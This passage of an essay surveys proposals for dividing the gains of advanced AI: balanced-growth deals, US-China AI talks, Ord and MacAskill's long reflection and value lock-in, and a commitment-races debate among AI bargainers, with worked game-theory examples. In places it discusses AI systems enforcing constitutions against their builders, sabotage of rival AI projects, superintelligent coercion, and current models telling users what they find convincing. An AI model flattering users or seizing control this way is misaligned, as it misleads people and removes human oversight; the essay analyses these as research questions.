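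Moorhouse accepts that neither reputational damage nor sanctions would deter a power that could dominate everyone. His main reply is that the parties should never let either side get that far ahead. They would agree to grow in proportion, keeping roughly the balance they started with. If one grew too fast or took more than its share, the other would retaliate while the breach was still small. Each side would then face a long series of small decisions about whether to keep its word, rather than a single one, and cheating on any of them would put future cooperation at risk.

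He names three conditions for this to work. Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both sides must care enough about the future. In an invented example, the deal is worth 100 a year to each side, and secret cheating adds 50 a year until the other side notices. Retaliation then permanently cuts the cheater's benefit to 80 a year. If each side values a benefit 5% less for every year it has to wait, a cheater caught after one year gains 50 and loses the equivalent of 380. Cheating is worthwhile only if it can stay hidden for seven years or more. But if each side values a benefit 30% less for every year of delay, cheating is worthwhile even if the other side notices within a year. If the breach is decisive, no retaliation follows, so neither patience nor inspections would deter cheating.

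Arms control offers a partial precedent. The SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, relied on satellites and, in some cases, on-site inspections to verify compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences as well, so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from breaking the agreement. Moorhouse suggests that AI powers might similarly leave each other a way to disable their systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2025, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter one another from trying to dominate by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

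But missiles are large, and countries took years to build them. Moorhouse concedes that a power might secretly amass the technologies it needed to break away, and that a rival would struggle to monitor them. Fast progress makes this worse, because if a power doubled its capabilities every four months while its rival stood still, a breach that went unnoticed for a year would leave that power eight times as capable.

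The parties could also make a more modest deal, covering only the resources likely to be useful in perhaps the next 20 years, and negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. An expiry date gives people time to learn, but it also brings back the danger the deal was meant to remove. Whoever is stronger when the deal expires will dictate the next one, and if both sides know this, they may race to be the stronger.

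Moorhouse also considers AI systems that would enforce a deal even against the government that built them, and closer integration of the kind European countries began after the Second World War. He is unsure whether any of this would hold two great powers to such a large bargain, but he is more hopeful than not.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to discuss AI, but not how to divide what it produces. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of wider trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

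US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

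Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

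None of this is a binding commitment, since either government could abandon it with little consequence. The incident channel might eventually help each side observe the other, which balanced growth would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Even then, a report that an AI system has broken into a website would reveal little about how capable a country's best systems are.

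American policy also conflicts with balanced growth, because the United States would have to stop trying to widen the gap with China before it could agree to grow in proportion. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In early December, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

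The two governments may not agree on the odds either. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

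## The case for keeping large decisions open until there has been reflection

A deal of the kind Moorhouse proposes would settle who controls most of the future before anyone had worked out what to do with it. Ord and another philosopher, William MacAskill, think people should work that out first. They argue that present values are probably mistaken in ways nobody has noticed yet, so people should put off decisions they could not later undo. Waiting would mean giving up the gains from early deals, which depend on nobody knowing the outcome, but they expect the losses from hasty decisions to be far larger.

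In Ord's plan, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keeps it there. It then takes its time debating what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards starts building it. Ord calls the middle stage the long reflection. He has suggested it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once said perhaps a million years.

Galaxies are constantly moving beyond humanity's reach, but *The Precipice* (2020) puts the loss at only about one part in five billion a year, or 0.00002% over a thousand years. If reflection improved humanity's use of the rest by just 1%, that gain would outweigh the loss from waiting up to about 50 million years. Catastrophe during the delay is a much bigger worry. With a 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have a nearly 10% chance of not surviving a thousand years, which is why Ord puts safety first.

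### Why present values are suspect

People who were confident of their values have often been badly wrong. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay defending a faster version of Ord's idea, points out that settlers leaving for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, that sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and that today they might take factory farming. People's confidence in their values doesn't show that those values are right, because they judge moral progress by the values they ended up with. MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people would now be congratulating themselves on how far morality had come.

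An error in moral theory could do just as much harm, because a technologically advanced civilization would be very good at producing whatever it aimed for. Suppose it created a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a wellbeing of, for illustration, 1. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, this has a value of a trillion. On a "critical level" view, a life improves an outcome only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 2, each of these lives counts as −1, and creating them makes the outcome worse by a trillion.

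The historical cases show that earlier societies were wrong, but not that more reflection would have corrected them. MacAskill thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through using them to persuade others. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values so far. MacAskill's main example of moral progress, the Quaker campaign against slavery inspired by Benjamin Lay, bore little resemblance to expert deliberation.

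A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that long chains of reasoning, including moral ones, go wrong unless people test them against the world, and concluded that humanity should reflect while it expands. This is a good argument for experiments, and MacAskill also wants more political experimentation. But it doesn't help with a decision like who gets the stars if people can only make it once.

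### A waystation

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage at which society is heading for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can still see the sense in climbing to higher ground. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

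He contrasts this with choosing an ideal society and aiming for it, which has a bad record, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and debate in which better arguments tend to win. It also includes keeping many futures possible and making the society stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, though these two aims are in tension.

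Reflection might not have to take long. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI able to do intellectual work could eventually achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. However, Ord told Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that recent leaps in AI had come mostly in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a system can check its answers and learn from the result. Answers to moral questions can't be checked in this way. He also complained that current models tend to give answers the user will find convincing, which is a problem if people rely on them for advice about what to value.

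### How commitments harden a direction

A civilization could lose its options without ever deciding to, through a series of commitments that each look limited.

A treaty banning a weapon restricts what governments do but leaves their successors free to want something else. Some commitments fix goals as well. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power could do this by giving an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution and putting it in charge of the AI systems that serve as soldiers and police. The dominant power would store copies of the enforcing system in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton interpret the US Constitution. He thinks two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could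 verify what the other's systems were built to do.

People might also make their own goals permanent. Someone who wants to obey a religious teacher, and alters himself so that he keeps wanting to, has no motive to reverse the change.

Commitments can also depend on each other. For example, one country might limit its army only as long as its neighbour supplies it with energy. The neighbour might supply energy only as long as a third country keeps its markets open, and so on through ten countries. If any country changes its pledge, the rest are released from theirs. Revising one pledge without ending the others therefore requires all ten countries to agree.

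Suppose each of the ten countries agrees to a sensible revision with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten agree is about 35%. With twenty countries, the chance that all agree would be about 12%. If only eight of the ten had to agree, the revision would pass with a probability of about 93%.

In practice, the countries' decisions wouldn't be independent. Overwhelming evidence for a change might persuade all of them at once, so the chance of agreement could be close to 90%. The countries could also try again. If each attempt had a fresh 35% chance, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded would be 88%. The arrangement becomes rigid only if the same country refuses every time, and a country that profits from the existing terms has a good reason to keep refusing.

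Commitments that allocate resources create holders of this kind. MacAskill's example is the settlement of space. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Even under Moorhouse's equal split, each side could use its 5,000 units to defend its share.

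Finally, commitments can bind successors who had no say in them. Until now, each generation has grown up with somewhat different values from its parents. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen, and it might become possible to choose human children's preferences too. He thinks a future dictator would need little surveillance, because the population could be designed to approve of him. Well-meaning parents could also entrench the morality of their day by making sure that their descendants shared it. If one of the ten countries consisted of people designed to like the current terms, its chance of agreeing to a revision would fall from 0.9 to nearly zero, and the chance of any revision would also be close to zero.

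### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of holding power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The leaders might begin by protecting only their own positions and later entrench particular laws or values too. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, and MacAskill thinks reaching it is probably already possible.

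Suppose, for illustration, that the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. They then have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, and almost no chance of lasting fifty. Making each period longer delays their loss of power but doesn't prevent it. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. To stay in power indefinitely, rulers therefore have to keep reducing the risk of losing it, as well as gaining time.

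Critics doubt that binding commitments would close off later revision, because values have changed constantly throughout history. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He expects the main causes of change to weaken as rulers stop dying, inventions run out and one power perhaps comes to dominate. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson answers that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and that software decays over time. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his argument, asked whether natural selection among several entrenched powers would continue to cause change. It might, unless each power could hold its territory against all the others.

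MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgment, but his argument for caution holds even if there is only a modest chance that he is right.

### Buying time a month at a time

The same process could help people who want to reflect. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that the country leading in AI might pause its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and then several more. Or that country could invite every other to a month-long convention on a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates might adopt a temporary, one-year constitution. Short steps are easier to agree to than a ban lasting decades, and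 each decision would draw on better information than the last.

One reader, Jacob Watts, pointed out that a series of ever longer constitutions looks a lot like sliding into lock-in. But he added that a ruler who wants power today will still want it in ten years, while people who are reflecting may change their minds, so it is less clear that each pause would lead to a longer one.

Ord told Wiblin that he would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at everything) to a pause, because a pause suggests that development will resume by default. A moratorium would stay in place until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it.

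When a decision needs unanimous consent, the default matters a great deal. Suppose ten countries must all agree to extend a one-month pause, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing at each review. The pause then has a 35% chance of surviving its first review and a 4% chance of surviving three. If all ten must instead agree to lift a moratorium, it survives each review 65% of the time, even though each country is 90% likely to favour lifting it. Requiring unanimity therefore probably ends the pause too soon and may well keep the moratorium in place too long.

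Ord admits that a moratorium could backfire. Developers might crowd just below the limit and accumulate computing power, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. But he thinks a moratorium could also become easier to maintain over time, as it came to seem normal and discouraged speculative investment.

### If someone else binds first

If an actor refuses to make permanent commitments, others who are willing to make them may decide the future instead. In the earlier example of two actors dividing a resource worth 100, the one that waited while its rival committed got only 20.

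In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill proposes preventing anyone from locking in their values. If everyone can see that nobody will be able to do so, competitors have less reason to hurry, skimp on safety or use military force to stay ahead. Ord adds that trying to win such a race is more dangerous than it looks, because a nuclear power about to lose its deterrent would have a strong incentive to strike first.

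An agreement to hold off on certain binding commitments would reassure actors who would be content to wait if they could trust each other. It would not stop an actor that already knows what it wants and loses little by committing early, so the others would need some way to stop it. The agreement would in effect be a binding commitment itself, so the parties would also have to trust each other's assurances, as in any other agreement.

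Schliesser, a political philosopher, objects instead that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislator without the consent of anyone living. MacAskill wants the future to be open-minded and morally exploratory, but many people deliberately hold closed, cautious moral views and would find some of his aims repugnant. Schliesser expects them to resist. Ord does take consent seriously, at least for superintelligence. He thinks building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. But there is no obvious way to ask people whether they consent to leaving everything else open.

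### Who would enforce the reflection?

MacAskill accepts that society has to lock in some institutions and ideas first to protect reflection and prevent a thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. His candidates include certain forms of free speech and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He fears that without such rules, the ideologies that produced the greatest military powers would suppress the others.

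Hanson thinks that enforcing a period of reflection could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Any central power strong enough to stop nations from competing, or to hold change back while people deliberate, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition. MacAskill gives this some support in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), where he told Wiblin that people with total power are less likely to reflect well because nobody argues with them.

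MacAskill therefore wants power to be spread widely. He also wants to lock in a deliberative process rather than an outcome, as he thinks the US Constitutional Convention did. If countries build superintelligence jointly, he prefers a coalition of democracies to any single democracy. If, for illustration, each democracy independently had a 20% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five members of a coalition would do so is 0.03%. But adding members also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a revision needed all five to agree, and each independently agreed 90% of the time, it would pass only 59% of the time.

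Hanson had attacked the long reflection more directly the year before his review, in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argued that the many small local choices of ordinary life add up within a few decades to practically irreversible changes. Preventing all of them for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. And if ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, which is the danger of a moratorium that needs everyone's consent to lift.

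This is a strong objection to stopping all change. Ord has since explained that he never meant the proposal to be so exact, and *For A Deep Reflection* agrees that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected. In a narrower version, people would keep inventing, trading and changing their customs, and delay only a few decisions, such as handing out star systems or putting an AI system in permanent charge of enforcing a constitution. This would require much less policing, although somebody would still have to prevent unauthorized launches.

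Another objection applies even to the narrow version. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, records the criticism that humanity could hardly eliminate existential risk without first making large, irreversible choices about global governance, space and human enhancement, which are the choices the reflection was supposed to inform. If this criticism is right, Ord's first two stages overlap, and people will have to make some permanent decisions while they are still unsure of their values.

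### Is it reckless to wait?

MacAskill's Forethought essay also considers an objection to keeping decisions open. A society that leaves its good values unprotected risks having fascists one day replace them, and many people would call that reckless. He replies that a fascist could say the same about the risk of communism or liberal democracy. Every side can use the argument, so it gives no reason to protect one set of values over another, and if everyone acted on it, each side would race to protect its own values first.

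Whether a society should lock in its values now or reflect first depends on how sure it is of them and how likely it is to lose them while it waits. In an invented example, a permanent future is worth 100 if the society's values are right and 10 if they are wrong. If the society thinks it has a 30% chance of being right, locking in now has an expected value of 37. If reflection would raise that chance to 70%, waiting has an expected value of 73, provided no hostile takeover reduces the value to zero in the meantime. The society should therefore wait unless it thinks the risk of a takeover is above 49%. If it already thinks it is 65% likely to be right, and reflection would still raise that to 70%, locking in has an expected value of 68.5 and is the better choice once the takeover risk is just over 6%.

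Ord and MacAskill's historical argument is aimed at the 65%. Slaveholding societies would have put their own figure at least that high.

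## The case that capable actors will avoid hasty commitments

Ord and MacAskill want people to choose to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for his warnings about superintelligence, thinks sufficiently capable agents would have no reason to hurry. In his view, commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. Making a threat is useful only if the target would give in, so an agent that wouldn't give in should receive few threats, as long as others can tell that it wouldn't.

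The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar defence in 1984. He imagined two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The victim can end his slavery by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because the bomber then gains nothing by making them. But if the bomber forgets this and threatens him anyway, ignoring the threat will kill them both. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to become someone who always ignores threats, but irrational for him to ignore that one.

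Defenders of updatelessness reject the second half of that verdict. An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning the other side's move. In the standard example, a stranger who predicts people well tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks a player for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads. Once she has seen heads, paying gains her nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average and refusing was worth nothing, so an updateless player pays.

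The same reasoning applies to Chicken. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver who throws out her wheel gets +1 if the other driver swerves and −10 if they crash. Suppose the other driver has a policy of going straight one time in ten when he sees a wheel fly out. Her average payoff from throwing out her wheel is then −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 she would get if both swerved. If she knows his policy, she has no reason to throw out her wheel, so he never has to risk the crash. The policy can't deter her if she doesn't know about it, and if she then throws out her wheel, he has a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

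### A rule for unfair offers

Yudkowsky explains his own approach with the Ultimatum game, in which two players get $10 if they agree on how to divide it and nothing otherwise. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on keeping $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so she averages slightly less than the $5 she could have had by asking for an even split. The table applies this rule to other demands. The true averages are slightly lower, because he agrees slightly less often than the table shows.

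| The other player keeps | He agrees | Her average | His average | Deals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5 | $5 | none |
| $6 | 83% of the time | $5 | $3.33 | 17% |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | 29% |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | 44% |

Refusing costs him money too. He would get $4 for certain by giving in to the demand for $6, but he averages $3.33 under the rule. But with these numbers the rule never costs him more than about 86 cents compared with giving in, and it removes the other player's reason to be greedy.

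The rule only barely removes that reason, however. Suppose one player in ten accepts anything and the other nine follow the rule. Someone who demands $9 from everybody now averages about $5.40, which is more than the $5 they would get from an even split. To prevent this, the nine would have to accept that demand only about 51% of the time instead of 56%. How often a player should reject unfair offers therefore depends on how many others accept them.

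The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. If the player who asks for $6 sincerely believes $6 is her fair share, about 17% of deals fail. In the earlier example, two AI systems demanded about 67 and 50 of 100 units of energy, and war was certain. Under Yudkowsky's rule, between a quarter and a third of their deals would fail, depending on which system made the demand. He adds that he is not at war with things that demand $6 and doesn't look for ways to threaten them back.

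The rule makes disaster less likely, but it doesn't make the two sides agree, and a 17% chance of failure is still large if the alternative to a deal is war.

### An easy problem for a superintelligence?

An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), went further and denied that agents are under much time pressure. An agent has to commit before it reads its rivals' commitments, and before it has done so much thinking that they can no longer simulate it to check what it decided. The post argued that neither deadline forces a rational agent to decide in a panic.

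The post mainly concerns superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that learn about each other by simulation, and each can delay running those simulations. Rivals on the same planet have less control, because one may seize the disputed resource or announce its commitment so loudly that the other can't avoid hearing it.

The post also proposed a way to make clashes less destructive. Two sides each commit to a share of a pie before looking at the other's choice. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. This second penalty lowers both shares, which increases the penalty further, until each side settles at 47%. Without it, a side could demand 70% at no risk, because it would get 70% from a rival that asked for only 30% and still keep 49% against one that asked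 for 51%.

A larger overlap leaves both sides with much less. If both claimed 60%, as DiGiovanni's two systems did, the same formula would leave each with 20%. If both claimed two-thirds, each would get nothing. The post predicts that superintelligences would guess each other's claims well enough to avoid this.

In a note dated 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent thinking about what to commit to might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw involving "rocks", agents that have made an ultimatum and cannot be talked out of it.

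The original argument was that nobody powerful would gain by becoming a rock, because rivals would commit themselves before finding out about it. But a rival could add an exception to its commitment to yield to any rock that became one without foreseeing the exception. This avoids a fight with those rocks and seems to create no new rocks, since anybody who becomes one to exploit the exception doesn't qualify. If many agents reason this way, though, the race to commit returns, and an agent wins it by rushing into an ultimatum without thinking about its rivals.

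A reader of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* had a different answer to the rocks, arguing that refusing a rock's demand punishes whoever decided to become the rock, even though the rock itself can no longer respond. If unfair agents often disguised themselves as rocks, others would grow suspicious of all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might be a better account than the original but was less certain that races end fairly. They still thought the pie rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

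### Why other skills may not carry over

Yudkowsky has a broader reason for optimism. He began work on his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational superintelligences would have to betray each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He suspected they would find a way to avoid this, and he suggests having the same suspicion about commitment races.

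DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, replies that the Prisoner's Dilemma and bargaining are different kinds of problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and need only a way to trust each other. Two programs that can read each other's code could achieve mutual cooperation by cooperating only with programs that do the same. In Chicken or the Ultimatum game, several outcomes waste nothing, but the players want different ones. Better technology can solve problems posed by nature, but in bargaining the obstacle is another player, who may be improving just as fast.

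The regret both sides will feel after a war also doesn't show that they would avoid risking one. A gamble can be worth taking even if it sometimes ends badly, and an agent with extreme preferences may accept a real risk of war for a good chance of a much larger share.

According to DiGiovanni, a commitment to fair demands solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents make the same commitment, or if the other side adapts its policy to yours. He sees no strong reason to expect either. An agent that insists on fairness refuses to adapt, since adapting would let others exploit it. Its rival may refuse for the same reason, after committing to a larger share. Agents might converge on one way of bargaining if it were plainly the best, but the best way depends on whom they have bargained with. Two systems that developed among different opponents could each learn a good method and still clash.

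He raises a similar difficulty for another of Yudkowsky's proposals, in which two sides that disagree about fairness make a series of concessions. Each side starts from the outcome it thinks is fair, say 100 points each, then offers 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98, and so on until their offers meet. Each step takes more points from the side making it than from the other side, so neither side gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

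DiGiovanni imagines an AI with bad goals, Clippy, and one with good goals, Friendly. Clippy expects that Friendly would back down if they didn't use the procedure. It also fears that Friendly would demand more if the procedure assured both of avoiding the worst outcome, so it declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had declined, which is harder to verify than most promises.

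Even so, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. He objects to how confidently others rule out the exceptions.

### Starting beliefs

Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, argues that updatelessness moves the disagreement between agents to their starting beliefs. An agent that responds to what its rival does can avoid a costly conflict, but the rival can then influence its choice. Ignoring the rival's actions prevents that influence but risks the conflict. An updateless agent settles this trade-off in advance, based on its beliefs at the time.

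With the Chicken payoffs, going straight is the better policy for a driver who thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. Suppose two updateless drivers each put that chance at 95%. Each expects an average of +0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, so both go straight and get −10. Neither has made an error in decision theory, and seeing each other coming doesn't help, because both have decided not to let what they see affect their choice.

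Yudkowsky disputes that updateless agents are afraid of information. He says they learn as much as anyone and respond to what they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but points out that the earlier self still had to decide which facts should affect its choice, and could decide badly. An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

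More intelligence may not be enough to prevent commitment races either. Soto compares the problem to Go, where a system that improves finds it easier to beat a human but about as hard as before to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He considers it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences could coordinate easily from the start without falling into commitment races, though he thinks practical safeguards could greatly reduce the problem.

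Soto also turned Yudkowsky's rule against itself by imagining an opponent who finds out what a player considers fair and punishes him for every dollar by which it differs from the opponent's own view. This gives the player a reason to change his mind about fairness. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse, however clever the opponent was. Soto replied that the player who refuses loses money too, and asked why most superintelligences should share Yudkowsky's attitude.

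### Ideal agents and the first capable systems

Kokotajlo replied to Yudkowsky that an agent following the rule for unfair offers isn't a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and that his claim was only about those. He agreed that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations well, but he was less sure about the AI systems people will actually build. If their designers ask experts what rationality is, they may get a standard theory that tells an agent to make the best of whatever situation it is in. A system might also pick up that habit because it works well without rivals. By the time the system could change its own reasoning, it might already be in a race.

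So he and Yudkowsky mostly agree about ideal agents but disagree about how much we can infer from them about the first capable ones. Soto's objection applies to ideal agents as well, because rationality doesn't determine an agent's starting beliefs. Yudkowsky has acknowledged a basic structural problem here that he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he was describing properties that a solution should have, and did not claim to have derived one.

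Kokotajlo later became more optimistic about real systems. He expects most of them to start out with learned defences against exploitation, as people do. For example, when a friend said during a board game that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move, Kokotajlo refused to comply. The more agents refuse, the less others gain by becoming bullies. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI could avoid thinking about what hostile rivals might commit to until it had worked out a good way to bargain.

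But a system that learns from people, or defers to them, may handle threats no better than they do. Kokotajlo conceded that much of the danger he foresees comes from AI systems deferring to people who handle threats badly. Such a system may also face threats unlike any in human history. For example, a superintelligent bully could demand that its victim build an AI to serve the bully and hand over control.

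DiGiovanni worries that early AI systems may have to bargain before they have thought much about commitment races. Being good at solving problems alone, or at cooperating towards a shared goal, doesn't make a system good at handling them. Developers could make matters worse by training a system to insist on fair shares with no safeguard against a rival that defines fairness differently. At a minimum, he would instruct AI systems to be cautious about making commitments when they might have to act without consulting anyone. Any people they consult would also need to understand commitment races.

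## Does inflexibility win bargains?

Both sides in the debate about commitment races accept that an actor that binds itself can take more from a rival that gives way. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how much this tactic is worth when the rival can use it too. Their answers depend heavily on how much each bargainer demands.

A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two parties have 100 units to divide. Without knowing the other's choice, each either commits to demanding *d* units, where *d* is more than 50, or stays flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets *d* and the other accepts what is left. If both commit, there is no deal and both get nothing.

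If both parties knew which of them would commit, the other would give way and they would never clash. But two strangers may have no way of knowing. Committing gains a party *d* − 50 if its rival is flexible. If its rival has also committed, it loses the 100 − *d* it could have had by giving way. The expected gain and loss are equal when the rival commits with probability (*d* − 50)/50, so in the stable mixture both parties commit with that probability.

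| Demand | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Both parties average less than the 50 they would get if neither could commit, though the loss is small when demands are modest. Under these rules, DiGiovanni's two systems, which each demanded 60%, would clash only one time in 25. If each demanded 90%, they would clash almost two times in three. Greedier demands make commitment more common because they leave the other party less to lose by risking a clash. A party that gives way to a demand of 60 still gets 40, but one that gives way to a demand of 90 gets only 10.

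The ability to commit is therefore worth a lot to a party whose rival lacks it. A party that can commit to demanding 90 gets 90 if its rival can't commit, but each averages only 18 if both can.

### Commitments that sometimes fail

Few commitments are certain to hold. A legislature may reconvene after all, or the third party to a bet may agree to cancel it. Suppose that each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*, and that a party whose attempt fails becomes flexible again without penalty.

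In this game, unreliable commitments are more tempting than reliable ones. A failed attempt leaves a party no worse off than not trying, so the party only needs to consider what happens if its attempt succeeds. A successful commitment beats staying flexible as long as the rival's commitment holds less often than (*d* − 50)/50, which is 80% of the time for a demand of 90. If *q* is 0.7, the rival's commitment holds at most 70% of the time, so trying to commit is best whatever the rival does. Trying yields an average of 78 instead of 50 against a rival that never tries, and 25.5 instead of 22 against one that always tries.

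So both sides try to commit. They clash 49% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 25.5. Both would be better off if neither tried, but neither can bring that about alone.

Perfectly reliable commitments at least allow a peaceful outcome, in which one side takes 90 and the other settles for 10. At *q* = 0.7 that outcome is no longer stable, because the side that was supposed to give way does better by trying to commit too. But unreliable commitments also do less damage. At *q* = 0.5, both sides still try to commit, yet they clash only 25% of the time and each expects 37.5, compared with 18 in the stable mixture with perfectly reliable commitments.

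The limit rises with the demand, from 20% for a demand of 60 to 100% for a demand of all 100 units. Both sides are therefore sure to try for 60 only if commitments fail more than 80% of the time, while any chance of failure is enough if they demand everything. If the parties can choose their own demands, each does best by asking for everything when it expects the other to do the same. At *q* = 0.9, they then clash 81% of the time and get an average of 9.5 units each.

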